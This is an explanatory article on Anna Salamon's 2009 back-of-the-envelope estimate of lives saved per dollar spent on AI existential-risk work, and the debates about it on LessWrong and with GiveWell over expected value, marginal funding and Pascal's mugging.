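# Anna Salamon's 2009 "eight lives per dollar" estimate and its critics

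## The 2009 talk and how the number was calculated

"Eight lives per dollar" is the usual name for a rough estimate of how much good people can do by working to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) kills everyone. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), presented it in New York on 4 October 2009, in the last talk of the two-day Singularity Summit. She estimated that every $100 spent, or every half day worked, would save about 800 lives. In the same year, the charity evaluator GiveWell expected the health charity VillageReach to save lives for under $1,000 each. At face value, Salamon's estimate implied thousands of times more lives saved per dollar.

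The estimate depends on the ideas of existential risk and expected value. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 people and a nine in ten chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 lives.

### The Institute and the Summit

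SIAI was a small nonprofit that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its aim as reducing "the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. I. J. Good introduced the idea of such an explosion in 1965, when he proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then far surpass human intelligence. Later writers called this event the technological singularity, which gave the Institute and its conference their names.

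A few large gifts paid for most of the Institute's work. Three donors gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, according to *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the Institute's tax filings. The largest gift came from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2009 the Institute also founded LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the later argument about Salamon's number took place. The Institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that total expenses were about $500,000 a year and that Salamon earned $36,000. According to its *Singularity Summit* (2010), GiveWell had taken up the subject because its followers kept asking about the Institute.

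The Summit began in 2006 as a joint venture of SIAI, Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The fourth, on 3 and 4 October 2009, was the first on the East Coast, at the 92nd Street Y in Manhattan. The audience was over 800 according to a review that Ross reproduced in *Singularity Summit 2009*, and about 900 according to Bailey's *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) in the magazine Reason. The speakers included Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Wolfram, who developed the mathematical software Mathematica. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) described Salamon as a former NASA researcher, and the host introduced her as one of the latest additions to the Institute's research staff.

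### The two talks

Salamon also gave the opening talk, in which she made the four claims that serve as premises for her closing talk. She said that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled explosion would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about, and that a controlled one could save us, so controlling it is worth the effort despite the difficulty. *Shaping the intelligence explosion* (Wood, 2009), published the same day, summarizes these claims.

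The argument depends mostly on the third claim. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon argued that a powerful AI will rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, whatever they are, and that most ways of rearranging people or their environment would kill them. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, called the talk a qualitative analysis. The closing talk quantified the same chain of events.

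The talk was titled "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation". A back-of-the-envelope calculation multiplies a few rough guesses to estimate the size of an answer, and Salamon spent much of the talk arguing that such calculations are worth doing. According to The New Atlantis (2009), a journal that live-blogged the conference, she argued that people act from roles and habit more than from goals. For example, she said, people spend four years in medical school because the role of doctor matters to them, without doing basic research on how salaries compare. The blogger was unconvinced and wondered why a role could not be a goal.

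Her remedy was to write estimates down and use them in choosing what to do. Of her own estimate she warned, "Don't trust this calculation too much." She said it contained "many simplifications and estimated figures" and that where an issue might be high stakes, the right response was to recalculate more carefully. This explains the odd title, since a person can use even a poor first estimate to judge whether a second one is worth the trouble.

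### From four guesses to 500 million lives

The calculation has four factors. A LessWrong post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, lists them because its author wanted to rerun the sum with different figures:

- Someone eventually builds AI, before humanity dies out in some other way: 80%.
- AI without safeguards kills us: 80%.
- We manage to build the safeguards: 40%.
- Current work is what makes the difference: 30%.

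Multiplying the factors assumes that each is conditional on the ones before it. The 40%, for instance, is the chance of managing safeguards in a world where AI arrives and would be deadly without them. The running product falls from 80% to 64%, then 25.6%, and finally 7.7%, which Salamon gave as 7%. Multiplying that by about 7 billion people gives roughly 500 million expected lives.

The 7% is the amount by which current work on safeguards reduces the risk of catastrophe from AI. The New Atlantis blogger reported it as the risk itself and guessed that it meant "a 7 percent chance of the world ending". On Salamon's figures, that chance is about 38%, which is the product of the chances that AI arrives (80%), that it would kill us without safeguards (80%), and that we fail to build them (60%). Since 30% of the successes depend on the current work, without it the chance of managing safeguards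 would drop from 40% to 28%, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 46%. The difference between the two risks, before rounding, is about 7.7 percentage points.

In the last step, Salamon expressed this total per unit of time and money. "You can divide it up," she told the audience, and the answer was "something like 800 lives" per half day of time, and the same per $100 of funding. The same point appeared on a slide as she spoke. Neither the live blog nor the LessWrong post records the total money or hours she divided by. The live blog notes only that she "breezes through more calculations", and the LessWrong post's account stops at the 7%.

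The result implies a total amount of money and work. Dividing 490 to 540 million lives by eight per dollar gives about $60–67 million. Dividing by 800 per half day gives about 600,000–670,000 half days, or about 1,200 to 1,350 years of one person's labor at 500 half days a year. The two rates are consistent with each other, since together they imply $100 per half day, or $50,000 per working year, which is in the range of what the Institute paid its staff.

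Salamon probably meant the $60 million to cover the work of a whole field over many years. It could not plausibly have been SIAI's own budget, which at $500,000 a year would have taken 120 years to add up to that much. This affects how much a donor to one organization could conclude from her number.

### Whose lives, and which dollar

Salamon's closing calculation counts only people alive at the time. In the opening talk she had mentioned 6.7 billion of them and all their potential descendants. Anyone who thinks future generations count would get a vastly larger figure, so in that respect eight lives per dollar is a low estimate.

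The estimate also has a smaller bias in the other direction. The first factor covers AI arriving at any future date. If it arrives in fifty years, many of the 7 billion people counted will already have died of other causes, so averting the catastrophe won't save them. Some of the people it does save will have been born after 2009, and the calculation was supposed to exclude them.

In either case, the estimate is large mostly because it multiplies by 7 billion lives. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance, multiplied by 7 billion, gives 7 million lives. One reader of the LessWrong post, who had built a small calculator with Salamon's figures as the defaults, pointed out that huge returns come out for almost any research on existential risk. So the size of the estimate is weak evidence for favoring this cause over, say, work on pandemics.

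A more serious problem is that dividing total benefit by total effort gives the average benefit per dollar across the whole program. Someone deciding whether to give $100 needs the marginal value, which is the benefit of the next dollar on top of what others will spend anyway. The two are equal only if every dollar does the same amount of good.

Salamon's figures can show how far the average value of a dollar might be from the value of an additional dollar. The first three factors and the 7 billion people together give about 1.8 billion lives, and the fourth factor, 30%, is the share of these that the current work saves. If that work costs $65 million, the average is about eight lives per dollar. Another $65 million might raise the 30% only to 35%, because the best people and the most promising ideas already have funding. It would then save about 90 million expected lives, or 1.4 per dollar.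 But if the first $65 million mostly built the foundations, and doubling it raised the 30% to 70%, the later money would save about 11 lives per dollar. The calculation has no term that a donor could use to judge which of these cases is closer to the truth.

### How robust the bargain was

After warning against trusting the figures, Salamon nevertheless said that she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust". She said a "soft takeoff", in which AI improves gradually rather than suddenly, might lower the answer by perhaps an order of magnitude, but that this would still be an unprecedented amount of good for a little money or time. She later withdrew the claim of robustness.

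Errors in the four factors multiply, so a modest overestimate of each can make the result ten times too high. The table shrinks all four factors by the same proportion and holds the implied total cost fixed.

| | As given | Each about 1.8 times smaller | Each 3 times smaller | Each about 9.5 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI eventually | 80% | 45% | 27% | 8.5% |
| Kills us without safeguards | 80% | 45% | 27% | 8.5% |
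| We manage safeguards | 40% | 22% | 13% | 4.2% |
| Current work decides it | 30% | 17% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Product | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Lives per dollar | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The second column of figures already uses up all of Salamon's allowance, and a reasonable person in 2009 could have held any of the probabilities in it. With each factor a third as large, the result falls 81-fold, to 0.1 lives per dollar, so the figure of eight lives per dollar was not robust at all.

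Salamon has more of a case for "bargain", which is a looser word. A tenth of a life per dollar is $10 per life, still about a hundred times better than $1,000. Her estimate would fall to that level only if all four factors shrank to the values in the last column, and few people who took the subject seriously would have chosen values that low for all four.

However, the fourth factor alone could raise the cost to $1,000 per life, with the other three unchanged, if the chance that current work makes the difference were about 1 in 27,000 instead of 3 in 10. This factor also has the least support. In the opening talk, Salamon argued at some length that AI could be powerful and dangerous. She called the task of doing something about it a tall order and named some areas for incremental progress, including moral psychology and theoretical computer science. That is a reason to think the chance is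 above zero, but it doesn't show whether the chance is 30% or 0.3%. Agreement among the people she had talked to could not show this either, especially if they shared her general picture of AI.

The LessWrong post's author found a different weak point while trying to reuse Salamon's figures. The post gives a 20% chance to a world where intelligence is "conceptually clean" and a 60% chance to one where it is slow and messy. Salamon's 7% then applies only to the clean world and contributes 1.4%. For the messy world, the author guessed 70%, 80%, 30% and 20% for the four factors, which contributes another 1.8%. The total is a little over 3%, less than half of the original, and the author was happy for all the inputs to be made smaller still. The post also suggests that work suited to clean AI might do harm in the messy world if it discourages research on making messy AI safe. Salamon's fourth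 factor can't account for this harm because it can't go below zero, so any such calculation will come out in favor of doing something.

### Reactions in October 2009

The number drew little attention at the time. Ross excerpted reports from Popular Science, Popular Mechanics and Reason. Where the excerpts mention Salamon, they discuss her opening argument, and none mentions lives per dollar. Khan, who had spoken with Salamon before, found the opening talk not too surprising and rushed at the end, and The New Atlantis called it a "fairly standard" speech on promise and peril.

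The same live blogger was harsher about the closing talk, complaining of a "strangely long wind-up" before the sum and writing that such estimates "always have a touch of the absurd about them", this one more than most. The blogger also asked whether Salamon thought she had invented utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. A comment elsewhere on The New Atlantis likewise gave her talk as an example of scattered attempts to revive that view. The complaint about utilitarianism is fair up to a point, since the sum does add lives together across people and probabilities. But a health ministry does the same when it compares two vaccines, and one can do that without holding that nothing else matters in ethics. The charge of absurdity was more a reaction than an argument, and because the blogger mistook the 7% for the chance of doom, the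 post did not address the factor that most needed defending.

According to the live blog, Salamon ended by saying that people should think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks of the Singularity, and that they should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. A calculation that might be right is enough to justify thinking hard about the Singularity. But she also used hers to ask for money for one organization, and it had no separate term for what that organization would add.

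## The dispute over the number on LessWrong, 2009–2014

Readers of LessWrong examined Salamon's figures more closely than the reporters at the Summit had. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* split her 7% between a "clean" and a "messy" kind of AI. A messy AI, in the post's sense, is a system that searches for better programs by experiment as well as by proof, so nobody can show in advance that its parts will work well together. The 1.8% for the messy world depended on a second institute devoted to making such systems safe, which did not exist. A donor to SIAI could therefore count only the 1.4% from the clean world, which is a fifth of Salamon's figure, or about 1.6 lives per dollar if the implied cost stays the same.

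Even the 1.4% holds only if SIAI's work does no harm in the messy world, which the author thought three times as likely as the clean one. If SIAI discouraged research on messy AI and lowered humanity's chance of survival in that world by about 2.3 percentage points, the whole gain would disappear. One commenter replied that most academics already worked on messy AI, so an extra unit of clean research would probably do more good. The author answered that very few of those academics were trying to make their systems safe. Both arguments concern the effect of an additional dollar, which Salamon's calculation left out. Another commenter, who declined to estimate the risk more precisely than "we are probably screwed", wrote that the more important figure for a decision was "how much difference my own possible actions could make on the margin".

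Another reader rejected the whole exercise and called statements such as an 80% chance that AI will kill us "entirely devoid of content". The reader argued that a crude comparison with similar cases often works better than a long chain of reasoning, which gives people more room to fool themselves. "Devoid of content" goes too far, since someone who gives 80% clearly disagrees with someone who gives 1%. But the post shows how easily such numbers spread. Its author adopted Salamon's four figures for the clean world for lack of strong arguments against them, which is a much weaker reason than having arguments for them.

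### A second estimate, and a slip of ten

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong post from about 2011, reached a similar result by a different route. It came from an evening's discussion at a Rationality Minicamp. The author assumed that one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, will have the key insight that makes AI possible, and that humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. On these assumptions, the way to reduce the risk is to persuade as many researchers as possible to take safety seriously, and the author proposed to do this with 100 good papers in the right journals.

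The author put the risk from AI at 10%, the share of researchers whom the papers would win over at 30%, and the cost of each paper at $100,000, roughly a year of a graduate student's work. The reduction in risk per dollar is:

0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

Multiplying this by 7 billion people gives 21 lives per dollar. The author wrote "a little over two", which is too low by a factor of ten.

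The slip matters because the author went on to look for errors big enough to spoil the result, which was so large that it made the author "instantly suspicious" of the model. The author reckoned that only a further penalty factor of at least 1,000 would stop AI safety from being an extraordinarily good deal. At two lives per dollar, such a penalty brings the cost to about $500 per life, within the range that charities were then claiming. At 21 lives per dollar, the factor would have to be about 10,000 to reach that range. The author also called the result marginal, but that depends on the model's assumption that the hundredth paper persuades as many people as the first.

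Commenters gave several reasons to lower the estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's co-founder, objected that worrying about safety doesn't give a researcher the ability to build a safe AI. He argued that persuasion could usually do no more than make that researcher stop, and the next one in line would then go ahead. Another commenter pointed out that commercial or military competition favors projects that cut corners, so the winner would not be a random draw. The same commenter thought that many of these assumptions also inflated the chances of a team at SIAI.

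The reader Guy Srinivasan put numbers on such doubts. He divided the estimate by ten because a less careful researcher might have the same insight before the careful one could finish a safe design. He divided it by another 30 because most of the researchers who accepted the argument would still not be careful enough. Together these reduce 21 lives per dollar to 0.07, or about $14 per life. Srinivasan evidently still thought the cause worth money, since he is listed among the donors who funded SIAI's matching drive that summer.

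A different reader asked why anyone should start from a 10% risk rather than 0.000001%. At the lower figure, saving a life would cost nearly $480,000, and digging wells in Africa would be a far better use of the money. The model's author had given no argument for the 10%, so there was no basis in the model for rejecting the lower figure. The author accepted that the simplifications inflated the result but doubted that they did so by orders of magnitude. One commenter concluded instead that a model that clever people had drafted and checked could "still ultimately be off by many orders of magnitude". Srinivasan's factor of 300 supports the commenter's view, although his numbers were guesses too.

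### The 2011 fundraiser

Salamon's own number reappeared in July 2011, in the comments on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). A group of donors would match every gift until the end of August, up to $125,000. The appeal quoted Peter Thiel, who called support for the Institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy", but it gave no price per life. A donor writing as Rain supplied one, citing Salamon's talk for eight lives per dollar "donated to SingInst". Peter Wildeford replied that this was "an awful, awful lot" and that, if the claim was true, his money would go to the Institute.

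Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on AI, answered that if a back-of-the-envelope calculation produces a number like that, "then it is probably wrong". He saw a long chain of steps with unjustified inputs, and he thought it very unlikely from the start that any charity did so much good. If rough estimates come out enormous by mistake more often than charities are enormously effective, an enormous estimate is probably a mistake. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell later made a formal version of this argument.

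Salamon had already multiplied her steps together, and each one had lowered the total, so the length of the chain is a valid objection only with respect to steps she left out. One of these was the step Rain had just taken for granted, that money for the field and money for SIAI buy the same thing.

A commenter called steven0461 tried to make the number look less strange. Saving eight lives out of 7 billion is equivalent to about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction for each dollar. Doubling the Institute's budget for a year would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing it, which did not seem obviously crazy to him. He added that he would not credit an organization with that much merely because it claimed to be reducing the risk. This rightly makes the estimate depend on evidence about the organization. The rate also can't hold for long, because if every dollar did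 as much good as the first, about $400 million would remove the entire 46% chance of catastrophe that Salamon's figures imply without the current work.

Michael Vassar, then SIAI's president, wrote that the figure agreed with his own estimates and that no credible method could give an answer at least ten times lower. Salamon had allowed for a tenfold reduction if AI improved gradually, and Srinivasan's penalties had reduced the estimate from a similar model by a factor of 300. Vassar may have had private reasons for confidence in the staff and their plans, but his claim was about every credible method. To support it, he would have needed to show what was wrong with the methods that gave lower answers.

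Paul Christiano, later a well-known researcher on AI alignment, challenged Steinhardt, arguing that a prior that low needs its own defense. SIAI would do no better than a charity that saves a life for $1,000 only if doubling SIAI's budget for a year had no more than a 1 in 14 million chance of preventing extinction. Someone can reasonably doubt the figure of 1 in 2,000 without thinking the chance is anywhere near that low. But someone unsure whether the true figure is one in ten thousand or one in ten million also has a poor basis for quoting eight lives per dollar to a prospective donor.

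Steinhardt also compared a plan with a 0.1% chance of cutting the risk by 90% to one with a 30% chance of cutting it by 10%. The expected reductions are 0.09% and 3%, so the second plan is about 33 times better. This is a useful point against appeals to the size of the stakes, which are the same 7 billion lives under both plans. A donor still has to compare ways of reducing the risk, and a high estimate for one doesn't show that it is the best. However, the factor of 33 is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. If the first plan had a 3.3% chance of success rather than 0.1%, the two would be equal, and in 2011 nobody had a good way to tell those chances apart.

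### Whose funding?

In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, someone recalled that Salamon had once arrived at eight lives per dollar donated, "no doubt impressively caveated". Another participant remembered the video but not whether the figure applied to donations to SIAI or to work on existential risk in general. An SIAI staff member there admitted being unsure how much a donation to SIAI reduced risk compared with one to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, or to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge money to charity.

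The blogger Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the Institute, removed the ambiguity in September 2013 in a post of numbers about MIRI, as SIAI was by then called. The post included the line "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" and attributed it to Salamon. The line spread without the rest of the talk, and a few months later it started an argument in a discussion about something else.

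That discussion was about effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Steinhardt (2014), in *Another critique of effective altruism*, wrote that the movement's history was "littered with over-confident claims". His examples came from global health, where researchers could at least count patients and bed nets:

- In 2009, Steinhardt wrote, the philosopher Peter Singer claimed that $200 could save a life. By 2011 the figure had turned out to be completely off.
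- Giving What We Can put the cost of saving a life through the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms, in the hundreds of dollars. This estimate also proved to be flawed.
- GiveWell put the cost for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, at up to $1,600. GiveWell expected the figure to rise, and it did. A later estimate quoted in the comments was about $3,400.

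A commenter also cited GiveWell's 2009 estimate that VillageReach saved a life for under $1,000. GiveWell had thought this figure reasonable because it rested on "so many conservative assumptions".

In response to Steinhardt's first example, another commenter quoted the 2009 book in which Singer discussed the $200 figure. It came from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who calculated that 100 nets at $10 each save one child a year for five years, so $1,000 saves five lives at $200 each. Singer had called the result not fully reliable, since it ignored nets that nobody used, and settled on a range of $200 to $2,000. Steinhardt had left out these caveats when he quoted the figure in his criticism of careless numbers. Someone else replied to the commenter that Singer had sounded much surer of $200 in a 1999 newspaper article.

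These cases give further reason to distrust Salamon's figure, but they don't bring it down to the level of ordinary charity. The estimated cost of saving a life with bed nets rose about 17-fold, from Sachs's $200 to GiveWell's $3,400. An error of that size would reduce Salamon's estimate to about half a life per dollar, or $2 per life. Her inputs had far less evidence behind them than Sachs's, so a much larger error would not be surprising. But ordinary charity also costs more than the failed estimates suggested, so eight lives per dollar looks better against a charity that needs $3,400 to save a life than it did against one that needs $1,000.

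### Misquotation and retraction

In the comments under *Another Critique of Effective Altruism*, someone offered Kruel's line as a further example of overconfidence. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, objected that the line left out Salamon's warning not to trust the calculation too much. He then quoted her next remark, that the bargain seemed robust, and disagreed, writing that the estimate was not "anywhere near that robust".

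Salamon agreed with him. She wrote that the issue now seemed more complicated to her than in 2009 and that she would no longer call a particular calculation robust. Her estimate of what a donation could do about AI risk was lower, "though still high". A reader asked for even a rough current figure, giving $1 to $50 per life as an example of a helpful answer. That range would have cut the original estimate by a factor of 8 to 400, but Salamon gave no number.

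The argument then turned to Kruel's honesty. One commenter could not find the claim in the video, and another replied with Salamon's exact words and the timestamp, and noted that a slide made the same point. The first commenter then accused Kruel of misrepresenting the estimate in three ways, saying that it was not about funding for MIRI, that Salamon had hedged it heavily, and that she had since retracted it. As evidence of bad faith, this commenter also cited Kruel's admission that he had often mocked MIRI and LessWrong when serious criticism would have been better, though the admission has no bearing on whether the line was accurate.

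"Misquote" is a fair word for what Kruel wrote. Salamon had spoken of lives "per $100 of funding" and had not named a recipient. She could not have named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2009, because the name did not exist yet. Kruel put the sentence beside her name, which invites readers to take it as her own words.

Kruel's line is easier to defend as a paraphrase, because supporters had read the talk the same way. The 2009 recalculation treated the 7% as the chance that SIAI's current work would save the world. Rain attached the number to SIAI two years before Kruel did. When a commenter applied it to the Institute's own budget, Vassar replied that it matched his estimates. Salamon had also closed the talk by asking people to fund the Institute. Kruel's wording would have been a reasonable summary of Vassar's view, but it needed the word "implied" to be a reasonable summary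 of Salamon's.

Kruel's accuser also misdescribed the talk by calling the estimate the value of a "positive singularity", to which MIRI studied only one route. Salamon estimated the lives saved per dollar spent on work toward a good outcome, and the value of that outcome was only one input. The accuser was right that funding MIRI is different from funding that work as a whole.

The charge that Kruel left out Salamon's retraction is wrong, because he posted in September 2013 and she did not make her concession until January 2014. "Retraction" is also too strong a word for most of what she said. She withdrew the claim of robustness outright, but she only lowered her estimate of the benefit, by an amount she didn't state, and she did not disown the method.

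One critic in the thread asked whether this was now MIRI's official position. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI, much like a university laboratory, had hardly any official positions, only the opinions of individuals at a given time. That rule is sensible for research questions but less satisfactory for a figure that a staff member had presented in public before asking for donations, and that remained in circulation for more than four years.

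The same critic thought the exact numbers mattered less than how Salamon had obtained them. The critic called the talk "a travesty of a Fermi estimate" (a back-of-the-envelope calculation), saying she had multiplied invented inputs to reach a self-serving result. Her concession doesn't resolve this objection, since a lower estimate can rest on equally arbitrary inputs. Salamon did work for an organization that stood to gain. But anyone who declines to give because they think the chance of success is negligible has also made up an estimate of the same unknown, without writing it down.

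The researcher Carl Shulman defended explicit estimates on similar grounds in another part of the thread. He argued that people have to choose between causes anyway, for instance when an employer will match gifts to one charity and not to another, and that every such choice implies a judgment about how much better one option is. Writing the assumptions out lets other people challenge them one at a time. Salamon's four factors made this possible, as the 2009 recalculation shows. Another participant mostly agreed with Shulman but drew a sharp distinction between a first attempt at a figure, meant to help people compare options, and a statement of what it costs to save a life. Salamon had offered her number as a first attempt, but within two years Rain was citing it to other donors as what a dollar to SIAI would buy.

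## GiveWell's case against the Singularity Institute, 2010–2014

GiveWell recommended only a few charities to donors, and in 2010 it concentrated on areas such as international aid, where it could look for strong evidence that a program worked. Its followers asked about SIAI, and their questions led its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, to return to the subject several times over the next four years.

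In a post of June 2010, an essay of August 2011 and a critique of May 2012, Karnofsky criticized a kind of argument in which the stakes are so high that a donor hardly needs any evidence about the charity. He was not answering Salamon, and did not mention eight lives per dollar in any of the three. Her calculation has some of the faults he described, but not all of them.

### The 2010 post and Pascal's mugging

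Karnofsky wrote in the June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog that AI brought enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think SIAI offered donors a strong opportunity to do good. A commenter, Paul Crowley, asked how any charity for people alive today could match one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky accepted the point if taken literally, and said that cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of investment. But he had discussed many ideas for reducing such risks, and none had convinced him that it would make a real difference.

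He was also bothered by how "non-contingent" the arguments were, because he thought they would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposed project or the people running it. This criticism only partly applies to Salamon's calculation. Good evidence that AI would be harmless would lower her second factor and therefore her estimate. But none of her factors depends on SIAI's plans, staff or record, so her estimate would have been the same for a much worse organization.

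SIAI's staff told GiveWell in a February 2011 interview that Vassar was working on a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition, so donations to SIAI did not always fund AI safety work. In January 2012 Karnofsky added that SIAI had at first implied it had no room for more funding, and had later implied that it did without spelling out why. If a charity has no use for more money, an additional donation saves no lives, even if earlier donations did a lot of good on average.

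Karnofsky compared donating to such projects with falling for "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the improbability, so paying has the higher expected value in a simple calculation.

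The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that a low probability doesn't by itself make something a mugging. In some American swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody considers voting there a mugging. Beckstead valued a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk at 70 million expected lives, which he thought mattered more than a good election result. A 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that reduction should then be worth paying for too, even though it lowers the risk by only one in a billion. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and very few work on existential risk.

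Karnofsky answered that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. He used "mugging" to mean a case where he had no sense of the probability, only a story with an enormous payoff and no serious evidence.

Beckstead then argued that a vague probability can still have a lower limit. He could not say how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, but he was sure the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replied that he was not comfortable setting any lower limit, however small, on SIAI's chance of success. He added that someone who felt confident the chance was above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

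That is a large concession. A 0.01% chance of saving 7 billion people equals 700,000 lives saved in expectation, and if SIAI needed 20 years at $500,000 a year to earn that chance, each life would cost about $14. To match a charity that saves a life for $1,000, SIAI would need only about a 1 in 700,000 chance. Beckstead's copper example does little to show whether SIAI's chance was that high, because copper has a long price history and nobody had ever tried to make a superhuman AI safe. But Karnofsky's refusal to accept any lower limit expressed his own uncertainty and gave Beckstead no reason to share it.

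When someone in a LessWrong discussion compared Salamon's 7.7% to a Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky pointed out that it was far too large to be one in the ordinary sense. Before checking the video of her talk, he promised to disown the argument if it relied on a chance of 1 in 2,000 or less. He found that she had used 7%, and remarked that people reasonably start internet companies at such odds. He thought the 30% for current work was arguably too low, because almost nobody else had been working on the problem. A critic objected that the 30% has to be the chance that humanity survives with the Institute's work and dies without it. It is much easier to have some influence on a success than to be necessary for it, so Yudkowsky's reason does not support the figure.

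In Karnofsky's narrower sense, the answer depends on evidence, not size. Salamon's estimate is no better grounded than its weakest factor, the 30%, so someone with no idea what that factor should be can't estimate the product either.

### Adjusting the estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky made a general objection to multiplying several rough guesses and treating the product as the value of a donation. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you also make a wild guess that $1,000 for medical research would save two lives. If only the estimates count, you should let the child drown and donate the $1,000 instead.

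Karnofsky proposed starting from a prior, meaning what one would expect before seeing the estimate, and adjusting it only as much as the estimate's reliability justifies. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate does this by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

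Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, worked out a more general version for GiveWell. The prior is a bell curve with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. The estimate is m₁, and its error has standard deviation s₁. The adjusted mean is:

(m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

Each number's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its uncertainty, so an estimate three times as uncertain as the prior gets a ninth of the prior's weight.

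Karnofsky declined to state a prior for charities, so this illustration of how the formula applies to Salamon's figure uses invented numbers. It measures lives saved per dollar on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where each whole step is a factor of ten. The prior has a mean of −3.5, or about $3,200 per life, and a standard deviation of 1. This is close to what David Barry, a commenter on the essay, thought GiveWell's view implied for one group of health charities. Salamon's eight lives per dollar is 0.9 on this scale. If the error in her estimate has a standard deviation of 3, the adjusted figure is (−3.5 + 0.9/9) / (1 + 1/9), or about −3.06.

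| | Error of 3 | Error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to Salamon's estimate | 10% | 50% |
| Adjusted median (log10 lives per dollar) | −3.06 | −1.3 |
| Cost per life at the median | $1,150 | $20 |
| Cost per life at the mean benefit | about $106 | about $5 |

With the larger error, the median falls about 9,000-fold, from eight lives per dollar to one life per $1,150. Salamon had allowed for only a tenfold reduction. Karnofsky objected to this sort of allowance, complaining that people multiply a doubtful estimate by 10% or 1% and consider themselves cautious, without asking how unreliable the estimate is or how far it is from anything they have seen before.

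Whether an error of one or three orders of magnitude is more realistic depends mostly on the fourth factor, the chance that a few people's current work decides the outcome. If each of the four factors could independently be off about threefold, their combined error would be about one order of magnitude. For the combined error to reach three, a single factor would have to be uncertain by almost that much. That is implausible for the chance that anyone ever builds AI, but not for the fourth factor.

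The formula also assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, which favors Salamon. The true figure can't exceed 100%, so her 7.7% can be too low by a factor of 13 at most, but it can be too high by any factor. Even unbiased estimates mislead people who pick the highest one, because the highest tends to be one that erred upward. Donors who noticed SIAI because of its extraordinary number were choosing this way. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) credits Smith and Winkler with the first formal description of this effect, in 2006.

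Karnofsky applied the same formula to the mugger. Value is measured in standard deviations of the prior, which has a mean of zero. If someone claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error is also X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001, so the mugger does worse by threatening more people. Someone who instead takes the claim literally but gives it a 0.01% chance of being right will pay if X is large enough.

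### The shape of the prior

The last row of the table is a problem for Karnofsky's argument. A donor who wants to save the most lives on average would use the mean benefit, which with the larger error is about 11 times the median. At that mean, one life per $106, SIAI would easily beat any charity GiveWell recommended. Half of the mean comes from a 1.5% chance that a life costs less than $10. Salamon's estimate only about doubles the mean, since under this prior even an unexamined charity has a mean benefit of one life per $220. So the conclusion depends on how much probability the prior gives to extremely good charities, about which there is very little evidence.

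The philosopher Toby Ord, of Giving What We Can, agreed in a comment that people should adjust their estimates, but he did not agree that a normal or log-normal prior suits cases like the mugging. A log-normal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, as in the example above. Ord wrote that even for health programs in poor countries, the log-normal curve doesn't fit at either end. Some programs do harm, and others save more money than they cost, which makes their benefit per dollar infinite.

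MIRI later paid for a detailed reply to Karnofsky by Steven Kaas, which appeared on LessWrong in 2013. Kaas had defended the plausibility of Salamon's figure two years earlier, as steven0461, and he now brought it into the dispute with GiveWell. He treated the estimate as either right or worth nothing. On that assumption, eight lives per dollar is a worse bet than a charity that saves a life for $1,000 only if the estimate has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000. He guessed that the figure was too high, but not by a factor of 10,000.

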